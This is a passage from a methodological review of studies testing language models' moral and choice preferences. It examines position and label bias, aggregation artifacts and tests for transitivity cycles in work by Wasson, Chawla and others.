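The indifference interpretation requires the converse, that a model has no preference between the options when it repeats a letter, but the results don't establish this. A constant pull toward one letter would also decide the choice between identical options, many choices where the model's preference is weak, and none where it is strong, just as a pull changes yes-or-no verdicts mainly near a tie. The pairs that should have been equally attractive still had an average preference of 1.8 in log-odds, or a probability of 0.86. Preferences were probably weaker than that average in the pairs where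 the model repeated a letter, but they weren't necessarily zero.

One of Buchanan and Foster's robustness checks helps to separate the two explanations. They sorted pairs without a clearly better portfolio into three groups by difficulty. The pull toward a letter should be strong in close pairs and weak in easier ones if the letter is a placeholder for indifference, but equally strong in all three groups if the pull is constant. For Llama 3.1 70B, the pull averaged about 0.56, and the groups differed by only 0.07. This model also locked on 59 percent of the equally attractive pairs, more than any other model. Its locks look more like a constant pull outweighing small preferences than a special answer for ties.

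In Gemma 2 9B, by contrast, the pull differed by 0.90 between groups, more than its average pull of 0.79. The size of this difference doesn't show whether the pull was stronger in the harder pairs, so the letter may still be a placeholder for this model.

*Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) summarises a related explanation from Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, that position bias arises when a model is uncertain between its top choices. This uncertainty is different from indifference, because a model may be unsure which of two grave wrongs is worse without judging them equally bad.

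### Tests that separate the explanations

Before interpreting a lock, a researcher should check that it isn't a scoring error. Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to choose or hedged in 26 of its 40 replies to a dilemma about pleasure and discipline, but Won and colleagues' software still picked out a letter from the text of those replies. The model seemed locked on the dilemma until Won and colleagues excluded them.

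Won and colleagues recommend reporting the locked share beside every measure of how committed a model is. The locked share shows which results are doubtful, and further questions can then narrow down the cause. The table lists the result expected under the simplest form of each explanation.

| Test | Indifferent, with a default letter | Weak preference, stronger pull | Not engaging with the content |
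|---|---|---|---|
| Make one option much better | lock ends | lock ends | lock remains |
| Make one option slightly better | lock ends | lock usually remains | lock remains |
| Compare the log-odds of "A" in the two orders | equal | differ by twice the gap | equal |
| Offer "equal" as a third answer | "equal" | often the preferred option | an answer unrelated to the content |

Researchers can test whether the model is responding to the content at all by making one option much better or worse than the other. In a moral survey, they could make one act harm many more people and leave the other unchanged. If the model still gives the same letter in both orders, it probably isn't comparing the acts.

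Slightly improving one option can distinguish indifference from a bias toward a letter or position. If GPT-4o is exactly indifferent between a car and $3,000, and prefers more money to less, it should choose $3,500 over the car in both orders. If it still answers "A" both times, it can't be indifferent at both sums. Mazeika and colleagues report only three widely spaced sums, so their example doesn't show how wide the range is in which the model gives the same letter in both orders. *A Cue's Hidden Price* applies a similar idea to shopping. When two products had equal prices, every model almost always chose the first one listed, and price differences could be used to measure how much the first position was worth.

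First-token probabilities may show a weak preference even when the letter never changes. If a model favours X over Y by 0.5 in log-odds and has a pull of 3 toward the letter A, the log-odds of "A" are 3.5 when X is labelled A and 2.5 when Y is. Half the difference between these values is the 0.5 preference for X. The corresponding probabilities are 0.971 and 0.924, so 20 sampled answers in each order would contain about 19 and 18 A's, which are too similar to reveal the preference.

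**Offering a tie.** In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) let 24 models answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends" instead of choosing. When the models compared abstract values, such as truthfulness and privacy, they gave one of these neutral answers in 48 to 100 percent of cases. Forced choices had evidently hidden a lot of neutrality or hedging.

Leaving out the neutral answers made the models' value rankings agree better with their forced choices in concrete dilemmas. For Llama 3.1 405B, the rank correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. But when the models could also give neutral answers in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them, because too few definite choices remained. Some versions of Mistral 3 8B were neutral in nearly every dilemma, which could be an answer habit.

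The two neutral answers also mean different things. "Depends" may be a sensible reply to a moral dilemma without implying that the options are equal. A useful test for the dispute about locks would check whether a model answers "equal" to the same pairs on which it repeats a letter when forced to choose. Mahajan and colleagues compared whole rankings, not individual pairs, so we can't tell from their results.

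The position of a neutral option needs balancing too. In *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model*, just moving the options made the model switch between answering and abstaining on 7.8 percent of the items in a social-bias test.

**Allowing reasoning.** If a model stops giving the same letter in both orders when it's allowed to reason, its earlier answers don't show what it would choose after deliberating. If it keeps giving the same letter, the result is harder to interpret, because reasoning doesn't reliably remove a bias toward a position or letter. Buchanan and Foster told four small open models to explain their reasoning before choosing a portfolio. The bias toward the first option grew in three and reversed in the fourth, Qwen3 8B. In Llama 3.1 8B, being listed first had the same effect as about 4.5 extra percentage points of expected return without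 reasoning, and about 14 with it.

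## Moral rankings tested with presentation order controlled

Two 2026 studies tested language models' moral rankings and tried to control for presentation order. Wasson and colleagues asked models which of two wrongs is worse, and Chawla and colleagues asked which of two people should be sacrificed in a runaway-car dilemma. In both studies, the models made choices that no single stable ranking explains. Whether those choices reflect the models' moral views depends on which parts of the question each study held fixed and which it averaged over.

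### Seven principles at six levels of severity

Wasson and colleagues used vignettes based on Moral Foundations Theory, which proposes that people weigh several moral concerns. Each vignette violates one of seven principles: physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, authority, loyalty or sanctity. The vignettes form six blocks of decreasing severity, with one violation of each principle per block. In block 1, a boy violates physical care by setting traps to kill stray cats. In block 6, a teacher violates it by hitting a student's hand with a ruler. The squirrel, bake sale and pizza vignettes all come from block 4.

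The five models were Llama 4 Maverick, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast, all with reasoning turned off. Each model judged the 21 pairs in every block in both orders. Wasson and colleagues analysed each block and order separately, which gave 12 sets of choice probabilities per model and 60 in total. They then tested whether each set fitted a single ranking that agreed with at least half of the choices in every pair, a decisive ranking that agreed with at least 90 percent of the choices in every pair, or a mixture of rankings that reproduced all 21 probabilities.

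The table shows how many of each model's 12 sets passed.

| Model | One ranking | One decisive ranking | Mixture of rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| Grok | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemini | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 4 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| All 60 sets | 36 | 8 | 13 |

A model can follow one ranking decisively and still fail the mixture test, as GPT-5.2 did in block 4 with the order reversed. This can happen if a model picks X over Y and Y over Z with a probability of 0.999 each, but X over Z with a probability of 0.95. Any mixture of rankings with the first two probabilities places X above Z at least 99.8 percent of the time, so no mixture fits all three. Sampling error can't explain the difference, because first-token probabilities contain none. Wasson and colleagues don't report how much tolerance they allowed.

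This also makes it hard to compare the models with people. In *(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment*, all 28 participants passed both the one-ranking test and the mixture test. But researchers can only estimate people's choice probabilities from repeated answers, which leaves room for error. People also did poorly on the version of the test that allowed fewer errors, so the models' low scores for decisive rankings aren't unusual.

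### What changed when the order was reversed

Reversing the order changed whether a set fitted one ranking in 8 of the 30 combinations of model and block, and whether it fitted a mixture in 5. In 26 of the 30, it changed either the ranking or the list of triples that violated transitivity. The clearest example Wasson and colleagues give is Grok's ranking of block 4, from worst to least bad:

- original order: physical care, sanctity, liberty, fairness, authority, emotional care, loyalty
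- reversed order: emotional care, authority, loyalty, fairness, liberty, physical care, sanctity

In the original order, Grok ranked running over the squirrel as the worst act. In the reversed order, the worst act was a man cancelling a blind date as soon as he sees the woman, and the least bad was eating pizza off a corpse. Grok's choice of act changed in 18 of the 21 pairs because it gave the same option number in both orders.

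In the count of 26, this near-reversal counts the same as a change in a single pair. The published rankings can be compared in more detail for the blocks where both orders produced a ranking.

| Model | Blocks with a ranking in both orders | Pairs that changed winner, out of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 1, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 1, 0, 0, 2, 1 |
| DeepSeek | 1, 3, 4, 5 | 3, 1, 3, 2 |
| Grok | 1, 4 | 20, 18 |
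| Gemini | 4, 5 | 17, 20 |
| Llama 4 | 5 | 20 |

In the blocks where a comparison is possible, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek changed their choice in 7 percent of pairs when the option order changed, while the other three models changed theirs in 90 percent. Order therefore had little effect on the first two models in these blocks, but it determined nearly all of the other three models' choices.

### Whether a constant pull explains the reversals

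As with Llama 4's reversed ranking, a strong constant pull would explain Grok's result if the original prompts listed the acts in roughly the order of Grok's original ranking, or the reverse. Wasson and colleagues don't state how they listed the acts, and they call the two arrangements only "1 vs. 2" and "2 vs. 1".

The order of the published vignette table, which lists fairness before physical care and physical care before liberty, doesn't fit a consistent preference for the first or second option. Grok chose physical care over both fairness and liberty in the original order and switched in both pairs when the order was reversed. If the original order had followed the table, Grok would have favored the second option in the fairness pair and the first in the liberty pair. Alphabetical order fails for the same reason.

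Comparing Grok with Gemini can test whether the pull is constant even if the list is unknown, assuming both models received the same prompts. Block 4 has 15 pairs in which each model gave the same number in both orders. If both models had constant pulls, their numbers would have matched in all 15 pairs or in none. They matched in 14 and differed on authority against emotional care, so at least one model's pull must change direction between pairs. A mostly constant pull still fits well, and Llama 4 and Gemini show a similar pattern in block 5, where they match on 17 of 19 such pairs.

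A recoding error could produce the same rankings. If the analysis recorded the answers of Grok, Gemini and Llama 4 from the reversed order by number instead of by act, choices that had stayed the same would look reversed. These models' reversed rankings, read backwards, differ from the originals in only 1 to 4 pairs per block, about as few as for GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek. A recoding error would also explain why the original rankings look sensible. A strong pull explains that only if the original list happened to be ordered roughly by severity, in either direction.

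Nothing else in the paper suggests such an error, and many models have strong position biases. Wasson and colleagues have published the raw token probabilities, so this is easy to check. If the bias is real, the probabilities will show that Grok gave the same number in both orders when it compared the squirrel with the bake sale.

### A cycle that appears in both orders

In four of the 30 combinations, reversing the order changed neither the ranking nor the violations. Two of these were GPT-5.2's rankings in blocks 3 and 4. The other two were violations in block 2, where GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek each had a single cyclic triple, the same one in both orders. The three acts are:

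- authority: a staff member talks loudly and interrupts the mayor's speech
- emotional care: a boy tells a woman that she looks just like her overweight bulldog
- loyalty: a former US general says publicly that he would never buy an American product

If the published table lists the acts in the direction of the cycle, both models judged the interruption worse than the insult, the insult worse than the general's remark, and the general's remark worse than the interruption.

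An ordinary position bias, which is the same in both orders of a pair, can't produce the same cycle in both orders. An act that wins from both positions must have the higher value, and fixed values always form a ranking. The cycle must therefore come from the content of the acts, or from a bias that differs between the two orders of at least one pair.

This is the study's best candidate for a genuine cycle, especially since two models share it. Its direction still needs checking in the published probabilities, because a constant pull could produce two cycles that run in opposite directions. Llama 4 also appears to have two triples that stay cyclic in both orders, one in block 1 and one in block 4.

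### An average that matches no single set

Researchers often average a model's answers over many questions before ranking its values. To see the effect of averaging, Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers for each pair of principles over all six blocks and both orders. Four of the five models then passed both the one-ranking test and the mixture test. All four ranked physical care first and loyalty last, and ranked the other principles in nearly the same order.

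Wasson and colleagues call this an aggregation artifact. They state that for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matches none of the model's separate sets. Their extended data support this for DeepSeek and Grok, but GPT-5.2's averaged ranking is identical to its block 4 ranking in both the original and reversed orders. DeepSeek's averaged ranking differs from its reversed-order block 4 ranking only in the order of fairness and emotional care, and Grok's differs from its original-order block 4 ranking only in the order of sanctity and liberty.

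The more serious problem is that averaging can create a good fit. If every set fits a mixture of rankings, their average does too, but the average can also fit when none of the sets does. This happened with Gemini's 12 sets. Gemini often reversed its choices when the presentation order changed, so many of its averages were probably close to one half. If every probability is exactly one half, an equal mixture of all possible rankings fits perfectly.

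Averaging can also create a cycle from two consistent rankings, as Wasson and colleagues show with invented numbers:

| | X over Y | Y over Z | X over Z | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 | ranking X, Y, Z |
| Second set | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0 | ranking Y, Z, X |
| Average | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.45 | cycle |

Something like this seems to have happened to Llama 4. Four of its sets had no cyclic triples and none had more than five, but averaging the sets produced 11, more than the 8.75 expected from coin flips. When averaging cancels out a strong position bias, small leftover differences decide which act has the majority.

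The average pools different vignettes as well as both orders, so it doesn't isolate the effect of order. The violation of emotional care is a boy laughing at an amputee in block 1 and a man cancelling a date in block 4. A model could reasonably rank the first above an act of disloyalty and the second below one. Averaging the two orders within each block would separate order from content, but Wasson and colleagues don't report those averages. In a few cases, the result follows from the published tables. GPT-5.2 would keep its rankings in blocks 3 and 4, because an act that wins in both orders also wins on average.

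Human raters judged the violation of physical care to be worse than the violation of loyalty in every block. The models may therefore have agreed in ranking physical care first because those particular acts were worse, rather than because of shared moral principles. Wasson and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and treat the principle rankings separately from the tests of transitivity, which don't depend on what each vignette represents.

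### Fifty people and a runaway car

Chawla and colleagues used 50 characters from the Moral Machine, each defined by a type of pedestrian and, in some cases, whether the person was crossing legally. They tested all 1,225 pairs in eight conditions (two orders and four wordings), with random letters as labels. In the three other tasks, models compared jokes, the populations of US cities and the half-lives of isotopes.

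Chawla and colleagues measured inconsistency with the strong-transitivity deficit. They first ranked the characters by their average share of wins. For every three characters X, Y and Z, ranked in that order, the deficit is the amount by which P(X,Z) falls below the larger of P(X,Y) and P(Y,Z), or zero if it doesn't. They then averaged the deficit over all triples.

Even a model with a perfect ranking will have some deficit if it answers with random noise. The researchers estimated how much to expect in four steps:

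1. Calculate each character's average share of wins against all the others.
2. Fit a curve that turns the difference between two characters' averages into a choice probability. The curve can have any shape, as long as the probability never falls when the difference grows.
3. Use the curve to simulate 1,000 complete sets of answers, with the same number of answers per pair as in the real data.
4. Compare the real deficit with the simulated ones.

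The real deficit was significantly larger in nearly every combination of model and task, and it remained larger within individual conditions. For the Moral Machine, the excess was positive in every condition for every model, and its median across conditions ranged from 0.026 for GPT-OSS 20B to 0.092 for OLMo 3 7B.

The deficit can be larger without a cycle than with one. Probabilities of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.6 fit a ranking and have a deficit of 0.35, while 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4 form a cycle with a deficit of only 0.2. Chawla and colleagues define a separate measure for weak transitivity, which would capture cycles. They leave it out of their table of results, so how often the models' choices formed cycles is unknown.

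For the same reason, the test rejects only the combination of a single score per person and the same kind of noise in every comparison, which is a narrower hypothesis than a single ranking. A model could have a perfect ranking and still choose more firmly in some pairs than in others, perhaps because two people who differ in one obvious way are easier to compare than two who differ in several. Wasson and colleagues' one-ranking test would allow this.

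### Fixing one order and pooling both

Analysing each order separately, as Chawla and colleagues did, leaves position bias in the data. Suppose X, Y and Z have values of 2, 1 and 0, and the model has a bias of 0.8 toward the first option.

| Order of the list | X over Y | Y over Z | X over Z | Deficit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z, X, Y | 0.858 | 0.550 | 0.769 | 0.09 |
| Y, X, Z | 0.550 | 0.858 | 0.943 | 0 |
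| Average of both | 0.704 | 0.704 | 0.856 | 0 |

The model has a perfect ranking, but the first list still produces a deficit. In one fixed list of 50 characters, some triples would have this arrangement in each order, so a constant pull could produce an excess in all eight conditions.

Their main analysis is stronger evidence on this point because it pools both orders. Pooling cancels a constant pull, as in the last row of the table, so such a pull can't explain the pooled result. But pooling also combines four wordings, and the result could arise because a model ranks people differently under each. The separate conditions rule out this effect of wording, though they don't rule out a constant pull.

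Averaging the two orders within each wording would control for order and wording at once. Chawla and colleagues describe a version of their data with the two orders averaged but don't report results from it. Even this averaging wouldn't rule out a bias that depends on both the pair of options and their order.

The random letters may cause a further problem. As written, the published procedure draws two letters for each pair and uses them in all eight conditions. If a model prefers some letters, its bias would therefore vary from pair to pair within every condition. Pooling wouldn't remove this bias either if each person keeps the same letter when the order is swapped. Elsewhere, the researchers describe choosing the letters "at inference time", which might mean that they drew new letters for every question. That would spread the bias evenly. They didn't repeat the analysis with the letters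 held fixed.

### Several rankings inside one model

Chawla and colleagues explain the inconsistencies by a mixture of rankings, which they call a "parliament of thoughts". The idea is that models learn from text by millions of authors with incompatible values, and from feedback by many people who judge the same answers differently. If ranking k has weight w_k, the probability of picking X over Y is

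P(X,Y) = sum over k of w_k × [a_k/2 + (1 − a_k) × σ(score of X in k − score of Y in k)]

where σ is the logistic function and a_k is the share of answers under ranking k that are coin flips. The coin flips represent cases where a model states that it is choosing at random.

The researchers allowed up to five rankings and used their weights to calculate an effective number of rankings. Two rankings count as 2 if weighted equally, but as about 1.4 if weighted 90 and 10 percent. For the Moral Machine, the effective number ranged from 1.00 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.89 for DeepSeek-R1 14B, and was 2.57 for human answers. The human ranking with the most weight, 59 percent, favored children and pregnant women, and Gemma 4 31B's single ranking was similar. A second human ranking, with 26 percent, favored law-abiding people of high status, such as doctors and executives.

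The mixture usually predicted held-out pairs at least as well as a single ranking, with the largest gains on the Moral Machine and the half-lives. This supports the claim that one score per person is too simple, but it is weaker evidence that the extra rankings are moral outlooks. The researchers fitted the mixture to counts pooled over all wordings and orders, so a position effect could appear as a second ranking. If a model followed one ranking when X came first and the opposite ranking when Y came first, the pooled counts would look the same as if it had picked one of the two rankings at random for each answer.

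Several of the results don't fit the explanation well:

- Gemma 4 31B needed only one ranking for the Moral Machine, but its median excess deficit within fixed conditions was 0.033, larger than that of GPT-OSS 20B, which needed almost four. Something other than multiple rankings must produce deficits in Gemma.
- Some models also needed several rankings for city populations. DeepSeek-R1 14B put Denver third in two of its rankings and 41st in the main one. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion, since there is only one correct answer. Confusion about moral questions could look just like a difference in values.
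- DeepSeek-R1 14B's 4.89 is close to the maximum of five. In simulations, the method recovered up to four rankings well but was less accurate with five.

Chawla and colleagues also say that their method can't distinguish several rankings from noise that is correlated across comparisons, and that no independent evidence yet confirms the rankings it finds.

Wasson and colleagues' mixture test is directly relevant to this explanation because it allows any combination of rankings, including all those that Chawla and colleagues' model can produce. With wording and order fixed, 47 of the 60 sets fitted no mixture. When answers were averaged over orders and vignettes, four of the five models fitted one. Pooling conditions can therefore make a model's answers look like a mixture of rankings even when its answers in any single condition don't. This doesn't refute the explanation, because the two studies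 used different models and moral questions, and the exact mixture test is very strict. To test the explanation properly, researchers would need to fit the mixture separately within each condition and check whether the same rankings reappear.

### How to judge an observed cycle

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober argue in *Transitivity of Preferences* that any claim that an individual violates transitivity requires "evidence beyond a reasonable doubt". Liu and colleagues measured transitivity, order and negation together. For testing a particular cycle, the steps below work well in the order given, because each rules out an explanation that could confuse the results of later steps.

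1. Repeat the three questions and collect new answers. Reusing the answers that revealed the cycle would favour cycles that arose by luck. With 20 new answers per pair, the winner needs at least 15 to be reliably ahead at the usual 5 percent level. With 100 answers, it needs 59. All three pairs must pass. First-token probabilities don't need this step.

2. Swap the order in each pair. The best result is that the same act wins in both orders of all three pairs, since a pull that is equal in both orders can't produce this. If the cycle appears only in the average of the two orders, a pull that differs between them remains a possible cause. If the cycle disappears from the average, it was probably an artifact.

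3. Swap the labels, so that each act has each label equally often in each order. If the researcher uses random letters, every question needs a new draw. A cycle that changes with the letters comes from label bias.

4. Reverse the polarity by asking which act is less wrong, or whom to save, in both orders. After recoding, the same act should win each pair. If the cycle appears under only one question, it may still be a real inconsistency in how the model answers that question, but the researcher shouldn't describe it as a cycle in the model's values generally.

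5. Simulate a pull. Give an imaginary model one score per act and the position and label pulls measured in the real model, and then ask it the same questions in the same arrangement. Repeat this with pulls that vary between pairs as much as the real ones do. The observed cycle should be stronger, or cycles more frequent, than in the simulations.

6. Simulate noise. Use a single ranking and the same number of answers per pair to find out how many cycles would occur by chance in the whole survey.

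In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between two tasks and then carry out the one they chose. Cycles were rarer in more capable models. They randomised the order for each question and found large position biases in several models. They corrected their preference scores for this bias, but they appear from their description to have counted cycles in the raw choices. Some of the decline in cycles could therefore be a decline in position bias. Simulating each model with its own measured position bias would show how much.

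The noise step is necessary because a test that allows no cycles is too strict. *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* (2024) calls a pass-or-fail test of rationality impractical for a similar reason. In their investment study, Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 8B to follow one specific trade-off between return and risk, then estimated that trade-off from its choices to within about 2 percent. Its transitivity score still fell, from 0.994 before the training to 0.958 after it. A model that closely follows a single scale of value can evidently still produce a few cycles.

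The table applies the six steps to the block 2 cycle in GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek, and to GPT-OSS 20B's cycle among the male athlete, the male executive and the old woman.

| Step | Mayor, insult and general | Athlete, executive and old woman |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | unnecessary with first-token probabilities | several answers per condition, but no published counts for this triple |
| Order | same triple in both orders, direction still to be checked | both orders pooled, no separate results |
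| Labels | "1" always on the first line | random letters, possibly the same for a pair throughout |
| Polarity | only "worse" | only "sacrifice" |
| Simulated pull | no | no |
| Simulated noise | unnecessary with first-token probabilities | for the whole set of characters, not for this triple |

Neither cycle has passed every step. Asking both questions about the mayor, the insult and the general, in both orders and with both label assignments, takes 24 prompts per model. Wasson and colleagues have already run six of those prompts.
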